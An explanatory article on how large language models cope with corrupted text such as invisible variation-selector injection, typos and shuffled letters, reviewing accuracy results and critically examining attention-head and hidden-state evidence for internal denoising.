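# Attention heads that focus on clean characters in corrupted text: how they are found and what they can explain

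## What happens when a language model reads corrupted characters?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can often make sense of text with corrupted characters. A model may still solve a maths problem when some of the words contain typos, when the letters inside the words are out of order, or when an invisible junk character follows every visible one. A filter for abusive messages needs this ability to catch messages with odd spelling, but the owner of an exam website may want chatbots to lack it, so that a student who pastes in a corrupted question gets a bad answer.

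One proposed explanation involves attention heads, small components that carry information from one place in the text to another. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (Zhuo, Ning and colleagues, 2025) reports that some heads attend mostly to the original characters when the text is full of junk, and that the model's internal state stays fairly similar to its state on clean text. The paper suggests that the model learns to focus on the clean characters as it processes the input layer by layer. However, a head can attend to the right characters without recovering the meaning.

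### Inside a language model

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens. A token is usually a word, part of a word or a single character, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. Most current models get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding, which *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes. The procedure starts from single bytes (for English, single characters), finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a large body of text, merges that pair into a new token, and repeats. To encode new text, the tokeniser applies the same merges in the same order, so a given word is always split the same way. A common word like "the" becomes one token, and a rare word becomes several. The vocabulary also allows other splits ("cat" could be "c" and "at"), but these hardly ever appear in training.

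The prompt "close the" is two tokens long. The model first looks up each token in a table that holds one vector, a long list of numbers, for each vocabulary entry. The vector for "the" then passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a running sum, called the residual stream, in which each layer adds to the vector rather than replacing it. The vector after a given layer is the hidden state of that position at that layer.

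Each layer makes two kinds of addition. Attention heads, of which a layer has many, move information between positions. At the current position i, a head computes a vector called a query, and at every position j up to and including i it computes a vector called a key. The score of a pair is the dot product of the two, divided by the square root of their length d:

score(i, j) = query(i) · key(j) / √d

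A function called softmax then turns the scores into attention weights, which lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1:

weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / [exp(score(i, 1)) + … + exp(score(i, i))]

Suppose that at "the", a head's score is 2 for "close" and 0 for "the" itself. Since exp(2) is about 7.4 and exp(0) is 1, the head gives "close" a weight of 7.4/8.4, or 0.88, and "the" the remaining 0.12. It multiplies each weight by a third vector from the corresponding position, the value, which holds the information the head passes on. It then adds the sum of these products to the residual stream at "the", which now carries information about closing as well as the article.

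The formula excludes positions after i because these models work from left to right. If "the" is broken into the separate tokens t, h and e, the position of the t therefore can't receive information from the h or the e. The model can combine the whole word only at the e or later.

The MLP, the feed-forward part of the layer, runs after the heads. It works on each position separately, transforming what the heads have gathered there from different positions. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the hidden state at "the" into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns those scores into probabilities for the next token. "Door" should have a high probability. The model then appends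 a token and repeats the process.

Researchers can record all of this, including every attention weight and hidden state, or they can intervene in the computation. Ablation switches a component off, for instance by setting its output to zero, to see what changes. Attention masking prevents chosen positions from attending to chosen others. Activation patching replaces a component's output in one run with its output from another run, such as one on the clean version of the same text. Intervening can show what a correct answer depends on, while recording shows only what accompanies it. For example, a head could attend to every clean character in a sentence but pass on nothing that later layers use, and recording its attention weights would not reveal this.

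### What corruption does to the tokens

The corruption that Zhuo and colleagues studied most closely uses variation selectors. These are 256 invisible characters in Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number. Each selector requests a particular form of the character before it, such as the emoji version of a symbol. Most characters have no alternative forms, so adding a selector to them has no visible effect. In *Smuggling arbitrary data through an emoji*, Butler (2025) showed that people can use selectors to hide a message behind any character. Butler's example, which FlowingData (2025) reproduced, is a lowercase g followed by a selector. It looks exactly like a plain g, but anyone who copies it also copies the selector.

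Zhuo and colleagues turned this into a defence for online exams. Their method inserts one, two or three randomly chosen selectors after every visible character, including spaces and punctuation, and the three versions are called 1-Inj, 2-Inj and 3-Inj. The question still looks normal to a student, but when it is pasted into a chatbot, at least half of the tokens are junk. The tokeniser also can no longer merge letters into words, because the selectors sit between them.

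In a February 2026 revision, they added two more familiar kinds of damage. Typos replace letters with lookalikes or keyboard neighbours, so an "a" may become @, 4, q, s or z. Shuffling changes the order of the letters within a word. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used milder versions of both, with one wrong key or one swap of neighbouring letters in each affected word.

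The table below shows what each of these does to "the", with ? standing for a selector. The splits in the typo and shuffling rows are typical but vary between tokenisers.

| Treatment | What a person sees | Tokens | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | the | the | 1 |
| Typo | tje | t, je | 2 |
| Shuffled letters | hte | h, te | 2 |
| Character-level tokenisation | the | t, h, e | 3 |
| 1-Inj | the | t, ?, h, ?, e, ? | 6 |
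| 3-Inj | the | t, ?, ?, ?, h, ?, ?, ?, e, ?, ?, ? | 12 |

Unlike the other methods, character-level tokenisation leaves the text unchanged. The researcher bypasses the tokeniser and feeds the model one token per character. This makes it a useful control, because it breaks up words exactly as injection does but adds no noise.

Typos also differ from injection because they can permanently destroy information. A few lines of code could strip out injected selectors and restore the original text, but if two digits of a price change places, the result is another plausible price, and neither a person nor a model can tell that anything is wrong. Accuracy figures for typos are therefore harder to interpret, since a model that gives the wrong answer may have read the altered price correctly. Zhu and colleagues found that altered numbers caused much of the damage in their maths problems. Among problems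 that four models had solved in clean form, swaps that affected a number made the answer wrong 77% of the time, compared with 33% for swaps elsewhere.

### How much accuracy the models lose

Most of the measurements use GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. The table gives Zhuo and colleagues' measurements of the percentage of problems solved under injection. "Thinking" means the model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek-Reasoner and DeepSeek-Chat are the thinking and ordinary modes of DeepSeek's model.

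| Model | Clean | 1-Inj | 2-Inj | 3-Inj |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4 | 88.5 | 80.0 | 70.6 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3 | 82.2 | 61.0 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 96.4 | 79.8 | 52.2 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 94.8 | 66.3 | 34.3 | 19.9 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 95.6 | 57.5 | 7.0 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 94.1 | 43.4 | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.6 | 10.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

These models score nearly the same on clean text, but under 3-Inj they solve anywhere from 1% to 71% of the problems. Within a family, larger models do better. Llama does much worse than its size would suggest, although the comparison is not quite equal because the instructions before each problem were in English for Llama and in Chinese for DeepSeek and Qwen. DeepSeek-Reasoner had the best score, 71%, even though three quarters of its input under 3-Inj was noise.

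Character-level tokenisation, which gives a model clean text one character at a time, helps separate the effect of the noise from the effect of splitting words into letters. Qwen3-30B without thinking drops from 94.1% to 91.4% on this spelled-out text, a loss of 2.7 points, but drops by 50.7 points under 1-Inj. Nearly all of its loss under injection therefore comes from the selectors. Smaller models lose much more from the splitting alone. Qwen3-1.7B falls from 85.3% to 58.6% on spelled-out text, and Qwen3-0.6B from 58.9% to 24.0%.

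Other groups have tested character-level tokenisation more widely and found that the performance loss varies a good deal by model. Zheng and colleagues ran three models on 20 benchmarks. On average, Qwen2.5-7B kept 90.8% of its normal performance, Llama-3.1-8B kept 79.4% and OLMo-2-7B kept 62.0%. On GSM8K alone, they lost 8.5, 16.0 and 35.8 points respectively. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used four sets of multiple-choice questions. Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B lost between 2 and 9 points on each set, while Llama-3.2-3B lost more than 30 points on every set. Yang, Yang and colleagues attribute the robustness to word recovery, in which a model rebuilds a word's identity in its hidden states, and they tested that claim by intervening on the models.

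Results in English also overstate how robust the models are in other languages. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, repeated the test in 27 languages and found average relative losses of 16% for Qwen3-8B, 21% for Gemma-3-12B and 41% for Llama-3.1-8B. Losses in English were comparatively small, and Ghosh and Jyothi suspect this is because English dominates the training data.

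Zhuo and colleagues tested Qwen3-30B with several kinds of noise and found that it did much worse when the inserted characters varied. The model solved 67.1% of the problems when every inserted character was the same selector, but only 2 or 3% when the selectors were chosen at random from all 256. Irregular spacing also hurt. Without thinking, the model solved 43.4% with exactly one selector after each character and 25.8% with a random number between zero and two, which is the same amount of noise on average. Both results are consistent with a process that learns from the prompt what to ignore, and finds this harder when the noise is less predictable. Other explanations are also possible. For example, a repeated selector is a single vector, which may simply disturb the hidden states more uniformly.

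When the junk character was the visible letter A, the model surprisingly did worse with one A after each letter (3.2%) than with two. This happened because the tokeniser often merged the single As with their neighbours, so the original letters no longer had their own tokens. When the researchers forced one token per character, the anomaly disappeared. It therefore seems to matter a lot that each clean character keeps a separate token, as it does when the junk characters are selectors.

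Longer text also lowers accuracy, but only when it is corrupted. Zhuo and colleagues put an irrelevant story about an arcade game in front of each problem. On clean text, even the longest version of the story made almost no difference (93.2% against 94.1%). Under 1-Inj, with the story corrupted as well, accuracy fell from 43.4% without a story to 37.0%, 28.9% and finally 5.2% as the story grew longer, whereas a program that skips every second character would work equally well at any length.

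Typos do more harm than shuffling. The same model solved about 48% of the problems when 30% of the words contained typos, 12% when 70% did, and 1% when all of them did. With shuffled letters, it solved 71%, 48% and 38%. The last figure is surprising, given that every word was scrambled, but shuffling keeps all the letters, whereas typos remove some.

The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier. In August 2026, Zhu and colleagues tested newer ones with typos in 10% of the words. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 84.5% to 70.6% with wrong keys and to 56.9% with swapped letters. Harmless fillers such as "um", which also lengthen the prompt, left it at 84.0%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fell from 97% to 93% with wrong keys and 82% with swapped letters. With thinking switched on, it fell further, from 96% to 87% and 73%. Each GPT-5.4 figure rests on only 100 problems, so a gap of nine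 points could be chance, but the averages over four benchmarks show the same pattern for both kinds of typo. Thinking had, however, helped Qwen3-30B under injection at 1-Inj. Perhaps a long chain of reasoning helps when the original text is still in the prompt and compounds the error when it isn't, but no experiment has compared the two corruptions in one model to test this.

The accuracy a model loses does not depend only on how many words are broken up. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, simulated text-scanning errors broke up more words than swapped letters did, yet they lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on GSM8K only from 95% to 91%, while swaps lowered it to 79%. The researchers attribute the smaller drop to the model's familiarity, from training, with the pieces that scanning errors produce. Swapped digits may also account for part of the difference.

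### Rewriting the problem before solving it

These percentages are an imperfect measure of how well the model understands the corrupted text internally, because models often write the problem out in clean words before they start to solve it. The clean version then becomes part of the input for every later token, so the model can work from that instead of the corrupted original.

Zhuo and colleagues measured how often this happens by sorting the answers of Qwen3-30B without thinking, under 1-Inj, into three groups. The model restated the problem correctly in 22.4% of answers, restated it with mistakes in 44.9%, and went straight to the solution in 32.7%. So 67.3% of the answers restated the problem, compared with 5% for Llama-3.1-70B. The true figure for Qwen may well be higher, because the model was given Chinese instructions with English problems, and answers that gave the problem only in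 translation were not counted as restating it. Qwen3-30B also did the sorting itself, so the classification was not independently checked.

The sorting instructions give an example of a faulty restatement. The original text has a robe that takes two bolts of blue fibre and half that much white fibre, and the restatement has a robot that takes two blue balls and half of a red one. The model evidently picked up some letters and the rough shape of the sentence, then filled in the rest with plausible words, turning "robe" into "robot" and "bolts" into "balls". This looks like partial reading, which scoring answers only as right or wrong would not detect.

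When the model restated the problem correctly, 93% of its answers were right, compared with 28% when its restatement was faulty and 33% when it gave none. The 33% shows that the model can sometimes solve a problem without first writing it out in clean English. It should be read cautiously, though, because the model's own behavior determined which problems went without a restatement, and these may have been the easier ones or the ones it had misread most badly. With heavier noise, the share of correct restatements fell from 22.4% under 1-Inj to 1.5% under 2-Inj and 0.2% under 3-Inj, and accuracy also fell sharply.

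Prompting can considerably improve accuracy on corrupted text. Instructing Qwen3-30B to remove the meaningless characters first raised its accuracy under 1-Inj from 43.4% to 66.0%, and with one worked example it reached 78.8%. Llama-3.1-70B went from 10.0% to 16.2% with the instruction and to 50.8% with the example. The corrupted problems were the same in each case, so Llama's original score of 10.0% understated its ability to recover the text.

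Broken-up words do seem to harm performance more on multiple-choice tests, where the model must name its choice at once and has no room for rewriting. Under character-level tokenisation, the three models tested by Zheng and colleagues kept 89%, 77% and 59% of their performance on multiple-choice benchmarks, against 93%, 83% and 65% on benchmarks with free answers. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a model writing a longer answer benefits because it can build on its own, normally tokenised text. The benchmarks also differ in other ways, so this comparison is only weak evidence that the answer format matters.

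Zheng and colleagues also found that a model's output can understate how well it read the prompt. Base models, which have been trained only to continue text and not to follow instructions, produce gibberish after a character-level prompt. Asked for a recipe, one began "I aam glade tio hear". But the gibberish was on topic, so the researchers conclude that these models understand the prompt, treat it as full of misspellings, and continue in the same style.

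Even when the model rewrites the corrupted text, we still need to explain what happens inside it. The model writes "the" as a single token, even when the worked example in the prompt spells its clean text one character at a time. Zhuo and colleagues had expected it to skip the junk and copy out t, then h, then e. To produce the single token, the model has to choose the whole word in one pass through its layers. It can sometimes guess from context, especially with a word as common as "the", but guessing won't recover the particular names and objects in a maths problem. At least some of the recovery must therefore happen inside the network before the first clean word appears, which is why Zhuo and colleagues mapped where each attention head directs its weight.

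## How were heads that attend to clean characters found?

Zhuo and colleagues found these heads by recording attention weights, without changing anything inside the model. They ran Qwen3-14B on GSM8K problems under 3-Inj and added up each head's attention to ASCII characters. ASCII is a set of 128 characters that includes the English letters, digits, common punctuation marks and the space. It covers nearly everything in a GSM8K problem and none of the selectors, so attention to ASCII characters is a measure of attention to clean ones.

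Zhuo and colleagues plotted the results as a heatmap. Each row is a layer, each cell is a head, and darker cells mean more attention to ASCII characters, on a scale from 0 to 1. The map for Qwen3-14B has 1,600 cells, since the model has 40 layers with 40 heads each. Some cells are dark, and the researchers conclude that "there exist heads that predominantly focus on clean characters".

### How the score works

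At position i, a head's clean-attention score is the total weight it gives to clean characters:

clean(i) = sum of weight(i, j) over every clean position j up to and including i

Under 3-Inj, the word "the" becomes 12 tokens, of which three are letters and nine are selectors. Suppose that at the last selector, a head gives a weight of 0.4 to the e, 0.2 to the h and 0.2 to the t, and divides the remaining 0.2 among the nine selectors. Its score at that position is 0.8, the total weight on the letters. The position i from which the head attends is called the query position. Averaging the score over query positions and problems gives one number per head, which sets the shade of its cell.

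The average doesn't show how a head's attention varies across positions. A head could score 0.5 by giving clean characters half its attention at every position, or all of it at half of the positions and none at the rest. Some positions also matter more than others. A head's attention at the e, where the model can first combine the whole word, is better evidence about word recovery than its attention at the t.

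### What Zhuo and colleagues conclude from the map

In the October 2025 version of the paper, Zhuo and colleagues claim only that such heads exist, which a single head in any layer would be enough to show. They add that the complexity of MLPs and of composition, in which later layers use the output of earlier ones, "makes it difficult to draw further conclusions about the underlying mechanism". They also list the lack of a worked-out mechanism among the paper's limitations.

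They conclude that the model probably removes noise implicitly, and not by a fixed rule such as "skip every selector". They list the model's behavior as evidence for this, but not the attention map. The model writes its clean version of the problem in ordinary word tokens, and it does worse on longer problems.

Zhuo and colleagues presented the February 2026 revision at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, as *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*. Its abstract is worded more confidently than the October version. The October abstract used the word "hypotheses" for its explanations of how models remove noise, while the stated aim in the conference abstract is to examine "the mechanisms by which LLMs remove perturbations to correctly comprehend text", which assumes that the models do remove them. The map still shows Qwen3-14B under 3-Inj, with the same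 caption. It has no direct counterpart for shuffled letters, since a shuffled word contains no inserted characters for a head to ignore.

The paper suggests more broadly that the model learns to focus on clean characters layer by layer, but some dark cells aren't enough to support this. For it to be true, attention would have to shift towards the clean characters through the layers, and that shift would have to be what makes the text readable.

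### Missing details

Zhuo and colleagues do not say how many problems they used for the map. They may have used only one or a few, since a plot of hidden states in the same appendix follows a single problem. Heads can behave differently on different texts, so a dark cell based on one problem would be weaker evidence than a dark cell based on a thousand.

They also do not specify the query positions. They could have averaged over every token in the prompt, averaged over only the clean characters, or used only the last token, where the model is about to start its answer. These choices can give the same head very different scores.

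A third gap concerns the text around the problem. If the instructions were in Chinese, as in the accuracy tests, attention to most of them counted against a head, because Chinese characters are readable but not ASCII. Some parts of the instructions are ASCII, though, such as the number 10000 in an example of the answer format. The chat template also adds ASCII tokens that mark who is speaking and where each turn begins and ends.

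The template matters most if the query position is the last token. A Qwen chat prompt ends with a few template tokens that open the model's turn. These are all ASCII, with no selectors attached, so a head that simply attends to the nearest tokens would score close to 1 without attending to the problem.

In the October version, Zhuo and colleagues promised to make their code public. The code for the map would settle all of these questions.

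*Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026) plots a more specific map of attention by layer and head, for models trained on text in which some tokens are corrupted. The map covers only attention from noisy query tokens to noisy tokens, averaged over several training runs. Each cell shows the difference between models that were first trained on synthetic data and models that were not. Both groups were tested on the same text, so the share of noisy tokens in that text cannot explain the difference. The differences were largest in layers 8 to 11, where the models with the extra training attended less from noisy tokens to noisy tokens.

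### What score would a head get by chance?

A head's score is hard to interpret without a baseline, which is the score of a head that ignores the difference between clean and noise characters. Zhuo and colleagues don't give one, but it follows from how they corrupt the text. With k noise tokens after every clean one, clean tokens make up 1/(1 + k) of the text, and a head that spreads its attention evenly gets this score. The baseline is therefore 0.5 under 1-Inj, 0.33 under 2-Inj and 0.25 under 3-Inj. A head that scores 0.5 under 3-Inj gives clean characters twice as much attention as they would get from an even spread, while the same score under 1-Inj only matches the baseline.

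This calculation assumes that each selector is one token. Most of the 256 selectors take four bytes in UTF-8, the usual text encoding, and a tokeniser with no entry for a selector has to split it into smaller pieces, at worst one per byte. If each selector takes m tokens, the baseline falls to 1/(1 + km). Under 3-Inj, the baseline is 0.14 with two tokens per selector and 0.08 with four, so even a score of 0.25 would be well above chance.

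Text around the problem also shifts the baseline. For example, 3-Inj turns a 240-character problem into 960 tokens, and 100 tokens of uncorrupted instructions bring the total to 1,060. The baseline is then between 240/1,060, or 0.23, if none of the instruction tokens count as ASCII, and 340/1,060, or 0.32, if all of them do.

None of these corrections comes close to 1, so they can't explain the darkest cells. They matter more for heads with middling scores, such as 0.3 or 0.4, which may or may not prefer clean characters. They would also affect any count of the heads that do. In their work on typos, Zhu and colleagues do make this kind of comparison, between the share of attention that corrupted tokens receive and their share of the prompt.

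### Heads that look back a fixed distance

A head can also score far above 0.25 without distinguishing letters from selectors. Under 3-Inj, every fourth token is a clean character, so a head that always attends four tokens back will attend from each clean character to the previous one, even if the text is meaningless.

Heads of this sort are common. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, searched for them in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3-8B and Gemma-7B. For each head and each distance Δ, they measured the average weight that the head gives to the token exactly Δ positions back:

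slash score(Δ) = average of weight(i, i − Δ) over positions and prompts

The name comes from the diagonal line that such a head produces in a grid of attention weights. They used 500 prompts of 6,000 tokens each and selected the heads with a score of at least 0.1 at some distance. A head can meet this threshold while sending 90% of its attention elsewhere, but 0.1 is still dozens of times the score that attention spread evenly over 6,000 tokens would give. All three models had such heads at distances below five. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, one head attends mainly to the current token, another to the token before it, and a third to the token two back.

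Cheng and colleagues then replaced the prompts with random tokens. The same heads still showed the pattern. Most scored at least half as high as on real text, and many scored higher than before. The pattern therefore depends very little on what the tokens are.

The explanation lies in rotary position embedding, or RoPE, the method by which these models keep track of word order. Before a head compares a query with a key, RoPE rotates each of them by angles that grow with its position in the text. The result of the comparison then depends on how far apart the two tokens are, as well as on what they contain. In the heads that Cheng and colleagues studied, the queries or keys before rotation are nearly the same for every token, so the content drops out and the score becomes a sum of waves:

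score(i, j) = A₁ cos(θ₁(i − j) + φ₁) + A₂ cos(θ₂(i − j) + φ₂) + …

Here i − j is the distance, the θs are the fixed speeds at which RoPE rotates different parts of the vector, and the As and φs are numbers that hardly vary from token to token. The peaks of the waves coincide at some distance, and the head attends there.

In principle, such a head can be almost perfectly precise. *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) proves this with a single wave, β cos(i − j − Δ), which reaches its maximum β when the distance i − j is exactly Δ. Every other token is a nonzero whole number of positions from that peak, so its cosine is less than 1. In a text of at most N tokens, the total attention on these other tokens is at most N·exp(−βg), where g is the gap between 1 and the next-highest value of the cosine. This bound approaches zero as β grows.

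Qwen3-14B also uses RoPE, so it probably has heads that attend a fixed distance back, although Cheng and colleagues did not examine that model. How dark these heads would appear on the map depends entirely on the query positions. The table shows the clean-attention score under 3-Inj for a head that puts all its attention at one distance, assuming one token per selector.

| Distance back | From a clean character | From the 1st selector after it | From the 2nd selector | From the 3rd selector | Average |
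|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

If Zhuo and colleagues averaged over every position in the corrupted problem, all of these heads score 0.25, which is chance. So does a head that splits its attention among several distances, such as one that favors recent tokens, because the character at each distance is clean a quarter of the time. Apart from small effects at the start of the text, a high average over all positions would therefore rule out this explanation.

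If only clean characters serve as query positions, the heads with distances of 0 and 4 score 1 and look like perfect noise filters. The head with a distance of 0 is especially misleading because it attends to the letter at its own position. It therefore carries no information from one letter to another and can't help put a word together.

One could check for this by using text in which the spacing varies. Zhuo and colleagues already made such text for their accuracy tests, including a version with two to four selectors after each character. If two, three and four are equally likely, the baseline stays at about 0.25, but the previous clean character is exactly four tokens back only a third of the time. For attention from clean characters, the score of a head that always attends four tokens back would therefore fall from 1 to 0.33. A head that attends to clean characters based on their content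 should keep most of its score. The check would have to exclude attention from a token to itself, because a clean character attending to itself scores 1 whatever the spacing.

### Heads that rest on the first token

Many heads put a large share of their attention on the first token of the prompt, whatever it is, so Cheng and colleagues left the first four positions out of their measurements. There is no sign that Zhuo and colleagues did the same, and including these positions can have a very large effect on the score.

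Suppose a head gives 0.8 of its attention to the first token and spreads the remaining 0.2 evenly over the corrupted problem, so that clean characters get a quarter of it, or 0.05. The head scores 0.85 if the first token counts as ASCII, which makes its cell among the darkest on the map, and 0.05 if it doesn't, which makes the cell nearly white. Leaving out the first token and rescaling the other weights to sum to 1 gives a score of 0.25, which correctly shows that the head has no preference.

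In Qwen's chat format, the first token is a special symbol that marks the start of a turn, and its written form consists of ASCII characters. A program that classifies tokens by their written form would count it as clean, while one that checks only the characters of the problem would not. Averaging over all query positions can correct for heads that attend at a fixed distance, but not for a head that attends to the first token from every position.

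The same problem can arise on a smaller scale inside the text, because spaces and full stops are ASCII characters too. A head that attended only to the spaces between words would score 1 despite ignoring the letters. It might still be useful, since rebuilding words depends on finding where they begin and end. Separate scores for letters, digits, spaces and punctuation would show how many of the dark cells belong to such heads.

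These effects probably don't explain every dark cell. Selectors are much rarer than letters in ordinary text, so a head could easily learn to tell them apart, and some heads in Qwen3-14B probably do. But the map alone isn't enough to distinguish those heads from ones that attend a fixed distance back or to the first token.

### The mapped model can't solve the problems

Without thinking, Qwen3-14B solves only 0.3% of GSM8K problems under 3-Inj, about four of the 1,319 test problems. It solves 94.6% in clean form and 91.5% when it gets the clean text one character at a time, so the selectors cause almost all of the failure. The map therefore shows heads in a model that almost never extracts enough from the corrupted text to answer correctly.

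This does not make the heads useless, because they might pass the right letters to later layers that fail to put them together. Qwen3-30B's restatements give some idea of how much of the original text the model can recover. Under 3-Inj, even when Zhuo and colleagues told the model to remove the meaningless characters first, it restated the problem correctly in only 5.2% of its answers and tried but failed in another 88.2%. With a worked example in the prompt, the figures were 5.6% and 94.4%. Since the model nearly always attempted a restatement, its errors evidently did not come from misunderstanding the instruction.

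The presence of these heads is therefore not enough for understanding. Linking them to understanding would require comparing problems the model gets right with problems it gets wrong, and Qwen3-14B gets almost none right under 3-Inj. Lighter noise would work better. Qwen3-30B has plenty of successes and failures under 1-Inj, so one could test whether the same heads score higher on the problems it gets right. But the heads would be harder to see on a map, because the baseline under 1-Inj is 0.5 and a head can score at most twice what it would get by chance, compared with four times under 3-Inj.

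## What does comparing hidden states on clean and corrupted text show?

If a model removes the noise from a corrupted word, its hidden state for that word should come to resemble its hidden state for the clean one. Comparing the two states is a more direct test than looking at an attention map, because it measures the result of the processing and not just where the heads attend. Zhuo and colleagues made this comparison in Qwen3-30B and found that the clean and corrupted states were fairly similar, but became less similar as the text got longer. Both results are hard to interpret, mainly because the hidden states of unrelated words can be even more similar.

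### Measuring similarity at the ends of words

The usual measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(a, b) = a · b / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Two vectors of 4,096 random numbers, the size of a hidden state in Qwen3-8B, would nearly always score within 0.05 of zero. A score of 0.6 is far above that range, but it still means an angle of 53 degrees. If one vector has length 1, the part of it that lies along the other has length 0.6, and the part at right angles has length 0.8.

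Token positions in clean and corrupted text don't match. "The robe" is two tokens in clean text and 16 under 1-Inj, where the second token is the selector after the t. Zhuo and colleagues therefore cut both versions after the same complete word and compared the hidden states of the shortened texts. At that point the model has received the same letters in both.

The match is still imperfect. A corrupted word could end at its last letter or at the selector after it, and the hidden states at these positions may differ. The later layers also help predict the next token, which is a word such as "robe" after a clean "the" but a selector after the e of a corrupted "the". The hidden states should therefore diverge in the late layers even if the model represents the meaning of both texts equally well. Zhuo and colleagues left out the final layer, where this effect should be strongest, but the layers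 just before it may also show it.

### Similarity by layer

In the October 2025 version of their paper, Zhuo and colleagues plotted similarity by layer for one, two and three selectors per character (1-Inj, 2-Inj and 3-Inj), and reported that it was above 0.6 for most layers. With thinking turned off, the same model's accuracy drops from 43% under 1-Inj to less than 5% under 2-Inj and 3-Inj. If similarity tracked understanding, the 1-Inj curve should be far above the other two, which should nearly coincide. A single figure such as 0.6 doesn't show whether the curves follow this pattern, and a similarity of 0.6 under 3-Inj would mean the model can reach that value with accuracy below 5%.

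The hidden states can also be fairly similar when the model reads the wrong word. If it reads a corrupted "bolts" as "balls", it has still recovered a short, countable plural noun in the right place in the sentence. Its hidden state could share all of these features with the state for "bolts" and differ only in the part that identifies the object.

### Does falling similarity rule out a rule?

To measure the effect of length, Zhuo and colleagues took a single GSM8K problem under 1-Inj, cut it after each word in turn, and averaged the similarity over the layers. The average fell as the text grew. The February 2026 revision, *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, concludes from this that the denoising is "implicit and not fully robust", arguing that more noise of the same kind would not affect a stable rule. It also cites the model's loss of accuracy on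 longer corrupted inputs.

The argument excludes an exact rule, which would keep the similarity at 1 for text of any length. But a model could follow a rule imperfectly, and several common features of these models would then make the results worse on longer text.

One is diluted attention. Suppose a head scores one particular character 4.6 higher than every other token. Since exp(4.6) is about 100, the character gets a weight of 100/(100 + N − 1) in a text of N tokens. A 240-character problem might have 60 tokens in clean form and 480 under 1-Inj. Halfway through the problem, the weight is 0.78 on the clean text and 0.29 on the corrupted text. By the end, it is 0.63 and 0.17. The head scores tokens the same way in both texts, but on the long corrupted text most of its output comes from the wrong tokens.

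Corruption also shifts token positions. In the same problem, a word that ends at character 40 is at about position 10 in the clean text and position 80 in the corrupted text. For the last word, the positions are 60 and 480. Distances between words grow about eightfold too, and in a model with rotary position embedding, attention depends on distance. The model might therefore combine the words differently even if it recovered every word perfectly.

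Errors can also build up, because the hidden state for a word reflects the words before it. If a rule recovered each word with a probability of 98%, independently of the others, the chance of having recovered every word so far would be 82% after 10 words and 36% after 50. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) found something like this in models that turn a whole sentence into one vector. As the level of character noise ε rose, the quality of the vector followed the curve

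f(ε) = (1 − c) exp(−(kε)^β) + c

with β at 0.96, which is statistically indistinguishable from 1. That is the shape one would expect if each corrupted character did its damage independently. In that study the noise level varied and not the length, but a longer text at a fixed noise level also contains more corrupted characters.

The instructions before the problem could produce the same decline. They were uncorrupted in the accuracy tests, and if Zhuo and colleagues also included them uncorrupted in this measurement, the early words of the problem had almost the same context in both runs. For example, if the instructions took up 100 tokens, the corrupted problem would account for only 40 of the first 140 tokens after 20 characters, but 480 of the first 580 after 240 characters. Similarity would then fall even if the model read every word equally well. The measurement also covers only one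 problem, so the decline could reflect that problem's particular words, for example if the rarer ones come late.

The accuracy figures are also inconclusive. The February revision adds the same irrelevant story to problems with typos and shuffled letters, and accuracy doesn't fall. When 30% of the words were corrupted, the longest version of the story raised accuracy by 11 points for typos and 6 for shuffling. Zhuo and colleagues think the model handles shuffled words implicitly too, so a loss of accuracy with length can't be a general sign of implicit processing. Injection, unlike typos and shuffling, multiplies the number of tokens, so diluted attention and shifted positions would explain the loss of accuracy with injection rather well.

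The one exception was text in which every word was shuffled, where accuracy fell from about 41% to 1% with even the shortest story. The drop is so abrupt that it may be an error, especially since the same table gives 3.5% for clean text with the medium story, which must be a misprint for 93.5%.

### Scrambled words in Llama models

Wei, Gao and colleagues (2025) used cosine similarity to study scrambled words in three Llama models, with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters (*Word Form Matters*). They used 7,556 passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, each with a target word of at least ten letters that the tokeniser normally keeps whole. They scrambled between none and all of the word's inner letters and left the first and last in place. Scrambling half of the inner letters turned "relationship" into "relatinioshp".

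Their measure, the Semantic Reconstruction Score, is calculated at each layer L:

score(L) = cos(x_original(L), x_scrambled(L))

Here x_original is the hidden state at the original word's single token, and x_scrambled is the hidden state at the scrambled word's last token, so the two are again aligned at the end of the word.

Before the first layer, the two vectors were unrelated at every level of scrambling. The score then rose with depth. Wei and colleagues describe reconstruction at the final layer as near-perfect under light scrambling, which affected a quarter of the inner letters. Under full scrambling, the score reached only 0.5, which they describe as 30% lower than under light scrambling. These figures imply a score of about 0.7 or 0.8 for light scrambling, which is high but not near-perfect.

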